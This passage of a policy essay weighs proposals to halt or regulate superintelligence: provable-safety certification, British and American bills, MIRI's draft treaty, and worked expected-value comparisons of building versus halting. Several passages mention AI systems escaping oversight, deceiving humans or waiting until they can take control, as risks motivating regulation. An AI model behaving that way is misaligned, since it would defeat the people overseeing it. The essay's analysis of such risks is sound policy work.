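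Regulators would also have to check combinations of machines. Suppose a hospital's tablet dispenser provably limits a patient to eight paracetamol tablets (4 grams) a day, and a drip provably limits the same patient to another 4 grams. Both guarantees can hold while the patient receives 8 grams, a dangerous overdose. The hospital also needs a limit on the total dose, and both machines have to check a shared record. Dalrymple and colleagues describe research on automatically deriving such agreements between components. In Melo and colleagues' terms, connecting two machines is an operation that may not preserve a proven property, so somebody has to prove that it does.

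Narrow parts can add up to a general system. Every general-purpose computer consists of logic gates, each of which only turns one or two binary signals into another. Separate systems that write code, search the web and draw up plans might each count as narrow, but a short program that passes tasks between them in a loop could turn them into a general agent. Yampolskiy's idea of using collections of narrow systems instead of a general one therefore depends on who or what connects them. A regulator could require a new certificate for each new connection, but anyone with the parts could write the short program at home.

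### A ban on everything else

Building only verifiable systems requires banning all others. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that general systems without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without such bounds. Tegmark and Omohundro also compare their joint scheme to American drug approval, though in their scheme hardware would enforce the rules automatically. The comparison supports Tegmark's call for quantitative bounds better than it supports the joint scheme, because drug companies supply evidence from trials rather than proofs.

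The ban's scope depends on which systems need a certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues would place the burden of proof on developers only above some threshold of risk or capability, which could exempt today's ordinary chatbots. Tegmark and Omohundro would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to refuse unproven code. Under either rule, a company could not train a more capable general system without a guarantee that no company can now supply.

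For the most advanced systems, then, this response amounts to a halt that lifts only for systems proven safe. Its supporters and Yampolskiy might agree about what to do with the next frontier model but disagree about whether anyone will ever produce such a proof. *On Controllability of AI* holds that even if a safe system were possible, nobody could prove it safe. If that is right, no general system will ever be permitted, and the ban will be permanent in practice. The theorems do not establish this claim, for the reasons given earlier, but nobody has refuted it by proving a general system safe.

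A proof is a clearer condition for resuming development than "somebody has solved alignment" because a machine can check it. Companies with billions at stake would argue over whether they had passed the much vaguer test. But a regulator would also have to approve the specification and the world model, and companies would have good reason to argue about those instead, because a proof checker can't establish whether they describe the right dangers.

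## Halting development: what, for how long, and until when

Two halts that stop the same work today can be different policies, because they may end on different conditions or never end. A ban on unverified systems would end for any system that somebody proved safe. In 2023, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. A six-month pause ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then.

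### What would end a halt

Some proposed halts would end when politicians act. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt construction until Congress passes a law that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. Congress could meet that condition with a weak law.

Other proposed halts would end when people know enough to proceed safely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. According to Miotti, the signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national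 security adviser. MIRI wants development to stop until somebody has solved alignment. Stop AI, by contrast, wants a permanent ban on general systems.

How long each halt would last depends on what is possible.

| Condition for ending the halt | If nobody can align a superintelligence | If somebody can, but nobody can prove it | If somebody can, and can prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date, or new rules in force | Ends anyway | Ends anyway | Ends anyway |
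| Scientific consensus and public support | Ends only by mistake | Ends if scientists accept evidence short of proof and the public agrees | Can end once the public agrees |
| Alignment solved | Ends only by mistake | Depends on whether "solved" means "proved" | Can end |
| A valid proof of safety | Never ends | Never ends | Can end |
| None | Never ends | Never ends | Never ends |

The impossibility results bear mainly on the middle column. Scientists often reach a consensus without a proof, as they have on the claims that smoking causes lung cancer and that the measles vaccine is safe. The signatories asked for consensus, so the lack of a universal verifier does not make their prohibition permanent. It would become permanent if most scientists adopted Yampolskiy's standard and refused to call anything safe without a guarantee.

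The Statement is too short to define who counts as a scientist for this purpose. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that would profit from ending the prohibition. Public support is a separate requirement. Even if everybody agreed that a superintelligence was safe, voters might reject it because they did not want to lose their jobs to it.

If Stop AI is right that nobody can ever control a general system, its permanent ban and MIRI's conditional halt would stop the same work for the same length of time, unless someone wrongly declared the problem solved. If Stop AI is mistaken, only MIRI's halt would let people use the solution. The best argument for a permanent ban is therefore that people would misjudge whether the problem had been solved. Companies would press for an early declaration of success, which could end MIRI's halt but not a ban with no exit condition.

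The British Parliament cannot prevent a later Parliament from repealing a permanent ban, and the US Congress can repeal its own laws too. In practice, "permanent" means that anyone who wants to lift the ban has to win a new vote, with no agreed test for when it should end.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel argued that the government should treat superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, accordingly defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

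This definition is based on what a system can do, whatever its aims. A system that could shut down every police computer in Britain would probably be illegal even if its developer had overwhelming evidence that it never would. The draft also rules out the defence that the developer meant to do good or was following a voluntary safety code. It has no clause for ending the ban, so the ban would remain even if alignment were solved.

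The definition of superintelligence has changed. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier amendment by Sobel that would have let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency. That amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. ControlAI's campaign page uses the term for AI that is more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A court could not easily apply the campaign page's definition, since there is no agreed way to compare a program's power with a nation's.

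Nobody would need a ban that took effect only once a superintelligence existed. ControlAI's draft therefore also covers what it calls precursors:

- Computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who their customers are, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for.
- Dangerous skills, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
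- Automated AI research. It would be a crime to pursue AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research without a person approving their aims and methods before each major stage.

The restrictions on skills could stop far more than superintelligence. If a developer's work noticeably improves a dangerous skill, the draft presumes a substantial risk that the work could contribute to a superintelligence. A model that gets better at finding faults in software will usually get better at breaking into it too. Miotti says the aim is to leave ordinary AI development alone, but a strict minister could use these rules to block most improvements to general models.

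A person convicted of developing a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is more, and the court would normally order the destruction of its models. Inspectors could enter business premises and test systems without letting the company watch.

### The American bill

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. Their first summary of the bill defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also included AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

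The first half of that definition covers general systems as well as superintelligence. The sponsors released it on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the bill might have outlawed a product already on sale. By the time the sponsors unveiled the full bill on 23 September, they had narrowed the definition to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, according to their release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

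The pause has a simpler trigger. It applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much to train GPT-4, so the pause would cover nearly every leading model since 2023. It would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

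This exit condition has little to do with alignment. An efficient department might be ready within a year, before researchers had learned much more about controlling AI. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts empty. The condition's effect on safety would depend on rules the department has yet to write. Those rules would require companies to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

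Roll Call also reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Taken literally, the ban would cover almost any chatbot, because a chatbot that can write fiction can also deceive. The department would have to set a tolerable rate of deception, which is the kind of threshold that safety cases need.

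People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

### MIRI's treaty

In November 2025 MIRI's researchers published a draft international agreement, centred on the United States and China, to prevent the "premature" creation of a superintelligence. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 leading AI chips. A cluster small enough to avoid monitoring could not quickly complete a forbidden run, because 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at full speed, would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. The draft would also restrict research that makes powerful AI easier to build, and it would last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe.

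| Proposal | Trigger | Exit | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bill, in ControlAI's draft | Ability to defeat the state's security forces; also computing power, dangerous skills and automated AI research | None, short of repeal | Up to life in prison; fines of up to 10% of turnover; inspections | Not law; the government declined to support it |
| American bill: ban | Performance above humans in most domains, or ability to destroy or disempower humanity | None, short of repeal | Up to 20 years in prison; corporate death penalty | Not law; little prospect of passing |
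| American bill: pause | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more | New department staffed and rules set | As for the ban | As for the ban |
| MIRI's treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations; some research | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Tracking of chips and checks on their use | A research group's draft |

### Support and opposition

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). It was considering narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Bills without government support usually have little chance of becoming law, and MPs often propose them to raise awareness (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI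 published by campaign group*, 2026).

The government has since moved closer to the campaigners' view of the danger but has not accepted their remedy. In October, Narayan (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that a specialist team would respond to major incidents involving AI agents. By December, Burnham was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. ControlAI's draft would make work on such AI a crime. Burnham instead wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" under which developers report incidents, independent experts check how they manage risk, and people can step in when a system goes wrong.

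The American bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill has supporters inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed it because he thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". His reasoning does not depend on disaster being certain or control being impossible.

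### Slowing down instead of stopping

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to set a pace. A slowdown is easier for companies to accept than a halt because work never stops, so there is no need for a condition for resuming it.

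Miotti's objection that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction holds only if the extra time is useless. If superintelligence is five years away and researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a reliable way to control it, they have about a 23% chance of finding one in time. If companies halve their pace and superintelligence takes ten years, the chance rises to 40%. These figures are invented, but extra time improves the odds whenever the yearly chance is above zero. If the chance is zero, as Yampolskiy believes, slowing down only postpones the danger, though that would still give most people alive today some more years.

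Miotti's criticism is more convincing if it is about who controls the pace. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill's sponsors said in early September that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour such promises. That was a little unfair, because OpenAI had paused some training in August. But OpenAI decided for itself when its pauses began and ended.

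Several industry leaders say they would go further if their rivals did the same. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. Amodei said much the same about slowing down. A law could give them this assurance about other companies in the same country, but not about foreign ones.

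### Whether anyone can show safety without building the system

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, objects that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe without building one. If he is right, the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could never end, because the evidence needed to end it could come only from building a superintelligence.

The objection depends on what kind of evidence people will accept. Researchers can prove things about a design without running it, and physicists ruled out the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere before they tested one. But a trained network's behaviour depends on what it learned, so a proof about that behaviour would have to wait until a laboratory had trained the network and therefore already had the system.

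Scientists could also study weaker systems and extrapolate, as drug companies do when they give a few volunteers a low dose of a new medicine before a large trial. This would support a consensus only if the behavior of weaker systems predicted the behavior of more capable ones, and it would not predict the behavior of a system that waits until it can take control.

A government that agreed with Ball might let one closely guarded laboratory build what everyone else was forbidden to. That laboratory would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which many supporters of a halt would find almost as frightening as the race they want to stop.

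Ball's point does not favour continuing development as usual. If building a superintelligence is the only way to learn whether it is safe, the first one is a gamble, and somebody still has to show that the gamble is worth taking.

### Effects on alignment research

Nora Belrose, who then led interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued against a pause in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023). She wrote that alignment researchers learn by trying methods on advanced models and seeing what goes wrong. Without access to new models, they might return to abstract theory, which she thought had achieved little. She added that a pause could lead developers to work in secret or move to countries with looser rules, and that progress might be dangerously fast once the pause ended.

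Events since then support part of her argument. Researchers studying the models of 2023 could not have learned what OpenAI's agents would do to Hugging Face. But a halt on more capable models would leave the existing ones available to study, and nobody understands those well. Interpretability researchers could study even a single unchanging model for years.

How badly a halt would hurt research depends on its wording. The American pause applies to new advanced systems. ControlAI's draft goes further, because research purposes are no defence for someone who intentionally improves a model's dangerous skills. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave to test whether their methods detect the misbehaviour. Under the draft, a researcher who trained a small model to be better at manipulating people might be committing a crime, even if the model never left the laboratory. An exemption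 for licensed research would solve this, but it would give companies a reason to describe more of their work as safety research.

Part of Belrose's worry about what happens after a pause can be calculated. If chips keep accumulating and the largest affordable training run grows fourfold each year, a company could do a run about a thousand times larger after a five-year pause than before it. That figure is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training. Still, developers would jump straight to a much larger system without anyone having studied the sizes in between. A halt could prevent this by limiting the supply of chips, as Sanders's data-centre bill would do indirectly, or by allowing only small increases in training runs after it ended.

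### Work that moves abroad

Work might move abroad under the British bill in particular, because ControlAI's draft applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. A London laboratory that rented computers in Texas would still be covered, since its researchers would be directing the work from London, but it could escape the bill by moving the researchers as well. The draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold an international ministerial meeting twice a year, which might eventually close this gap.

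American lawmakers worry mainly about China. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition (Browne, 2026). Miotti is less trusting and wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and use their control of the chip supply to deter everyone else.

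Browne's argument works only if governments believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that believed this would have no reason to build one, even if its rival built one, but a government that expected to stay in control might see a decisive advantage in building one first. Trump seemed to take the second view when he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

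A real proof that superintelligence is uncontrollable would be very useful to campaigners for a halt, because it would show that nobody could gain control of a superintelligence by building it first. Rice's theorem does not show this, and a president could accept the theorem and still expect American engineers to control the particular system they built.

### Lost benefits

About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that a superintelligence might help to cure. Suppose, very optimistically, that it would prevent all of these deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, or about 0.7% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If a superintelligence would prevent only one million deaths a year, a reduction of about 0.01 points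 would be enough.

This comparison can justify a temporary halt quite easily, but a permanent halt also gives up the benefits in every later year. On the optimistic assumption, the lives lost because of the halt would equal the whole present population after about 140 years. Supporters of a permanent halt therefore need a much higher estimate of the risk, or a much lower estimate of the benefits, than supporters of a short halt.

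Casar said that the American bill would not pause every AI system, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Work on narrow systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could continue. But companies also use general models for medical research, and a threshold based on training operations would apply equally to models that design medicines and models that design advertisements.

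### The power that enforcement requires

ControlAI's draft would let a minister order a developer to stop using its systems for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no law. The minister could renew the order any number of times after explaining the reasons to Parliament. Inspectors could not enter private homes, and the minister would have to consider whether a less drastic measure would be enough. These are real safeguards, but courts and legislators would struggle to check a minister's claims about what a secret model can do.

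Enforcement would also become harder with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would need about 4 × 10²² in five years and 1.7 × 10²⁰ in ten, which a single H100 chip could do in about two days. The government would then have to monitor individual chips rather than data centres. A halt on research would slow this trend, which is why MIRI's treaty includes one, but it would prohibit work on some ideas as well as restrict machines.

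Supporters of a halt can reply that governments already inspect chemical plants and guard nuclear material without becoming tyrannies. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so for now governments could do most of the monitoring at those companies. This makes a halt of five or ten years much easier to enforce than one of a century. Unchecked AI companies could also gain dangerous amounts of power, so a critic who worries about concentrated power has to weigh that risk against the power a halt would give governments.

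### A halt without a guarantee

Yampolskiy demands a guarantee from anyone who would build a superintelligence, but no one can guarantee that a permanent halt would hold either. Every future government would have to keep it, and every secret project would have to fail or be discovered. If the chance of a breach is a constant 1% a year, a halt is more likely than not to fail within 70 years.

Past bans have had mixed results. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly two decades. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has worked far better. When some factories in China broke it, scientists detected the banned gas in the atmosphere, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. A secret AI training run releases nothing that scientists could measure from another continent, although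 a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide.

ControlAI's draft allows for failure. It would require the government to plan for a superintelligence already built in Britain or abroad, and to rehearse the plan every six months. ControlAI evidently wants to make superintelligence less likely and does not claim that a law could make it impossible.

That is a reasonable aim, but it relies on comparing probabilities, which the demand for a guarantee rules out. If no chance of catastrophe is permissible, then no policy is permissible, including a halt. An advocate who defends a halt because it makes catastrophe less likely has accepted that probabilities matter, and must then compare the risk under a halt with the risk under strict safety cases or a slower pace.

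Advocates can fairly argue that a failed halt is less dangerous than failed safeguards on a superintelligence, which may kill everybody, because the system somebody builds after a halt fails may not be catastrophic. If there is a 63% chance of a breach within a century and a 20% chance that the resulting system destroys humanity, the risk over the century is about 13%, and the halt will also have delayed the danger. But the people who break a halt are likely to be less careful than the average developer, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to correct their mistakes. That might raise the 20% to 40%, which would double the risk. A halt could even be worse than no halt if only careful developers obeyed it.

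## Choosing between the responses under uncertainty

Nobody knows whether a safe general AI system is possible, or how long a halt would last before somebody broke it. Governments still have to choose, because doing nothing is in effect a choice to let companies keep developing AI. They can at least work out which of these uncertainties, if resolved, would change their decision.

### A worked comparison

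All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and a reader who dislikes them can substitute others.

Let q be the probability that nobody can build an adequately safe general system. If nobody can, building one anyway leads to catastrophe with a chance of 80%. If somebody can, the chance is still 5%, because developers make mistakes. The overall chance of catastrophe from building is

P = 0.8q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.75q.

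Suppose success is worth 20, catastrophe −100, and a halt that holds 0. The expected value of building is then 20(1 − P) − 100P, or 20 − 120P. Building would be better than a halt that was certain to hold if P were below one in six, which means q below about 0.16.

But a halt can fail. Suppose somebody breaches it with probability h, and the system they build has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected value of a breach is then half of 20 plus half of −100, or −40, so the expected value of the halt is −40h.

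| q | Chance of catastrophe from building | Value of building | Value of a halt, h = 0.2 | Value of a halt, h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14 | −8 | −24 |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 5 | −8 | −24 |
| 0.2 | 20% | −4 | −8 | −24 |
| 0.3 | 27.5% | −13 | −8 | −24 |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | −31 | −8 | −24 |

The halt is the better choice once q exceeds about 0.24 if h is 0.2, or about 0.42 if h is 0.6. Once q exceeds 0.6, even a halt that is certain to fail is better than building, because law-abiding developers would then be more dangerous than the people who break the halt.

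A government could also ban general systems but allow verified narrow ones. If these are worth 8 for as long as the ban holds, the policy is worth 8(1 − h) − 40h, or 8 − 48h. With h still at 0.2, that comes to −1.6, against −8 for a total halt. But narrow systems keep chip factories running and AI engineers employed, which might make a breach easier. Allowing them is still better than a total halt unless it raises the chance of a breach from 20% to more than a third. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a halt, would also permit narrow systems for problems in biology and medicine, and more kinds of AI as people came to understand them better.

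Someone who accepts a limited risk would build only if P were below some limit. When h is 0.2, building is better than the halt for any P below 23%, a limit that no regulator of aircraft or reactors would consider. It is this high because the example makes a catastrophe only five times as bad as success is good. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead, building is never better than a halt that holds, and the halt with h at 0.2 is better than building once q exceeds about 0.09. The threshold for q never falls below about 0.07, however bad the catastrophe, because a breached halt can end in the same catastrophe.

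### What a theorem changes

A theorem about whether safe general systems are possible can affect this choice only by changing q. Suppose a government starts with both q and h at 0.2, so building is slightly better. Mathematicians then prove a result that was twice as likely to be true if safe general systems are impossible as if they are possible. The odds of impossibility double from 1:4 to 1:2, so q rises to a third and the government should switch to a halt. If h had been 0.6, the same theorem would not have changed the decision.

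Rice's theorem and the other versions of claim A don't change q, since they hold whether or not safe general systems are possible. A proof of claim C, that no system is both general and safe, would raise q close to 1, though some doubt would remain about whether its assumptions fit real systems.

Some results fall between these extremes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses toy models in which researchers can enforce strong alignment guarantees, and finds that catastrophic outcomes are still possible for a wide class of tests and environments. Assuming that training favours simple functions isn't enough to estimate how probable these outcomes are because, as the paper points out, changing the formal language that defines "simple" can make the probability of any given function as large or small as one likes. Until somebody knows which definition real training follows,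 the result is a reason to raise q a little, but we can't tell by how much.

People can also believe that q is high without any theorem. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky takes much the same view as he did in 2008. He claims that people are not on course to solve alignment in time, not that it would be impossible given a hundred years and unlimited retries. On this view, q might be close to 1 for a system built this decade and much lower for one built a century from now. The worked example uses only one q, so it leaves out the main benefit he would expect from a halt.

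### Disputed inputs

The example also treats h as fixed, although h depends on what governments want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a leading state and a lagging one. In the model, a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks. Confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more situations, because neither side can be sure the race is winnable. This suggests that q and h are linked, since leaders who believe, like Browne, that a superintelligence would escape every state's control have less reason to break a halt.

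*Against Coercion* (2026) is more pessimistic about h. It accepts that never building a superintelligence would be the only absolute guarantee of safety, but argues that rival states cannot reliably enforce a ban. It cites the fact that no pause followed the open letter of March 2023. But that letter was only a request, so its failure is little evidence of how a treaty with inspections would fare.

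The 50% chance of catastrophe after a breach should also depend on q, because if nobody can build a safe system, people who break a halt can't either. Suppose their chance of causing a catastrophe is 80% if safe systems are impossible and 20% if they are possible. The threshold for q above which a halt is better then falls from 0.24 to 0.20 when h is 0.2, and from 0.42 to 0.35 when h is 0.6.

People disagree most about the payoffs. A halt that holds is worth 0 in the example, but everyone now alive would still die eventually. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only people who already exist. If they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, barring catastrophe, then building it raises their life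 expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97%. In his more detailed models, which allow for progress in safety research and for later years of life being worth less than earlier ones, high risks are still often worth accepting.

The simple version of this arithmetic would also justify killing 97% of people today to give 1,400 years of life to each of the other 3%, which hardly anyone would accept. Counting only existing people also leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct. The statistician Olle Häggström thinks Bostrom's paper supports the accelerationist position, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

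*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a much lower figure than Bostrom's, though its author was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger risks than humanity should. Better safety techniques might therefore lead these actors to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back, so the total risk might not fall.

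A government doesn't need to settle all of this if every credible estimate supports the same choice. In *'We simply do not know'* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for such cases. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having, whatever the probabilities within that range. Likewise, if h is 0.2 and credible estimates of q run from 0.3 to 0.9, a halt is better across the whole range, but if they run from 0.05 to 0.6, break-even analysis doesn't settle the choice.

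### Precaution without probabilities

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some uncertainty cannot be measured. Sunstein thinks such uncertainty is rare in regulation but gives AI as a possible case. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. If the list is just "possible" and "impossible" for safe general systems, q is a half, but splitting "possible" into "possible but hard" and "possible and easy" lowers q to a third. When h is 0.6, the first value favours a halt and the second favours building. Sunstein rightly calls the method arbitrary.

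The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to human extinction from AI. It argues that the principle could in theory require regulation because scientists still disagree about the danger, and it criticises opponents who use the uncertainty to ignore calls for action. This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof of danger before acting, but it doesn't help a government choose between a halt and strict safety cases, because both are precautions and the principle requires only that precautions be cost-effective.

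Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that such a rule leads "in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A halt to AI development might delay a cure for cancer or drive the work into a secret laboratory, so the rule, strictly applied, forbids halting development as well as continuing it. Sunstein suggests that people overlook this problem partly because they dislike losses more than they value gains of the same size, and partly because they neglect the side effects of regulation.

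### Minimising the worst outcome

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule reasonable only in special circumstances, most clearly when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, built a narrower precautionary principle on these conditions in 2006. He imagines a choice between two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, and the extra $50 means little to you, the second option is clearly better. Gardiner adds that only realistic threats should count.

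Advocates of a halt can make a good case that AI meets the first and third conditions, but the second is much harder to meet. A patient with an incurable disease might care a great deal about what a superintelligence could do, and Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and safety.

A more basic problem is that a halt can fail. In the worked example, the worst outcome of building is −100, and so is the worst outcome of a halt, in which somebody breaches it and causes a catastrophe. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer the halt. It favours the halt only if a breach is too unlikely to count as realistic, or if a breach could not be as bad as open development.

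Whether pessimism about probabilities favours a halt depends on what a government knows about both q and h. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two justifications for concentrating on the worst case. Risk avoidance gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Ambiguity aversion 
requires people who cannot assign sharp probabilities to decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Suppose a government knows only that q lies between 0.05 and 0.5. If q is 0.5, building is worth −31, while a halt with h at 0.2 is worth −8. But the government doesn't know h either. If h could be anything up to 1, the halt could be worth as little as −40, and a pessimist should build.

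Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, states that people must apply precaution symmetrically. He also warns that local caution can add up to global incaution, for example if every careful country stopped and left the work to a careless one. People must also exclude far-fetched scenarios, but he finds it difficult to draw that line in a principled way. Supporters of a halt may consider it far-fetched that enforcing one would create a permanent world tyranny, and their opponents may think the same of extinction.

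In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but finds it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. By 2024 he considered strong protective measures reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he named AI as one such case. He also noted that earlier writers had applied worst-case reasoning to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples he thinks now look badly out of date.

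### The burden of proof

In 1998 a meeting of environmentalists and scientists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity, not on the public. Yampolskiy similarly puts it on AI developers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a halt that would end only when humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI development will not cause a catastrophe.

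Yampolskiy's demand for a guarantee and the "justified confidence" standard both put the burden of proof on developers, who therefore lose if the evidence is inconclusive. But a developer with good evidence might meet the "justified confidence" standard and never be able to give a guarantee. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how strong the evidence must be, rather than who has to provide it.

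Opponents can also use the rule to argue against a halt. Monitoring the world's chips and imprisoning researchers are risky too, so a strict reading of Wingspread would require campaigners to prove them safe. The better reasons for putting the burden on developers are that they know the most about their systems and profit from them, and that a government can lift a mistaken halt but cannot reverse an extinction. The last reason is a much stronger argument for a halt that governments intend to review than for one they intend to keep forever.

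### The value of finding out

The worked example gives a way to measure the value of that flexibility. With q and h both at 0.2, the best available choice is to build, at −4. Suppose that before deciding, the government could learn for certain whether a safe general system is possible. It would have an 80% chance of learning that one is possible, in which case it would build, at 14. Otherwise it would halt, at −8. The average is 9.6, compared with −4 without the knowledge, so the knowledge is worth 13.6, more than two-thirds of the value of success.

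A short halt might provide that knowledge. Suppose it carries a 5% chance of a breach, and the government builds afterwards if research has not answered the question. Ignoring any harm from delay, the short halt is better than building at once if research has at least about a one in seven chance of answering it. So someone who thinks building is better than a permanent halt can consistently support a temporary one.

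Proposals differ on how long a pause should last. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), advises governments to prepare for a long one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. To the objection that AI could automate alignment research and make a short pause sufficient, it replies that companies have not published detailed plans for this. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom prefers to move quickly until a general system is possible, then pause briefly before using it fully. Researchers would learn more from studying a nearly finished system than from speculating about one, but the temptation to break a pause would also be greatest at that stage.

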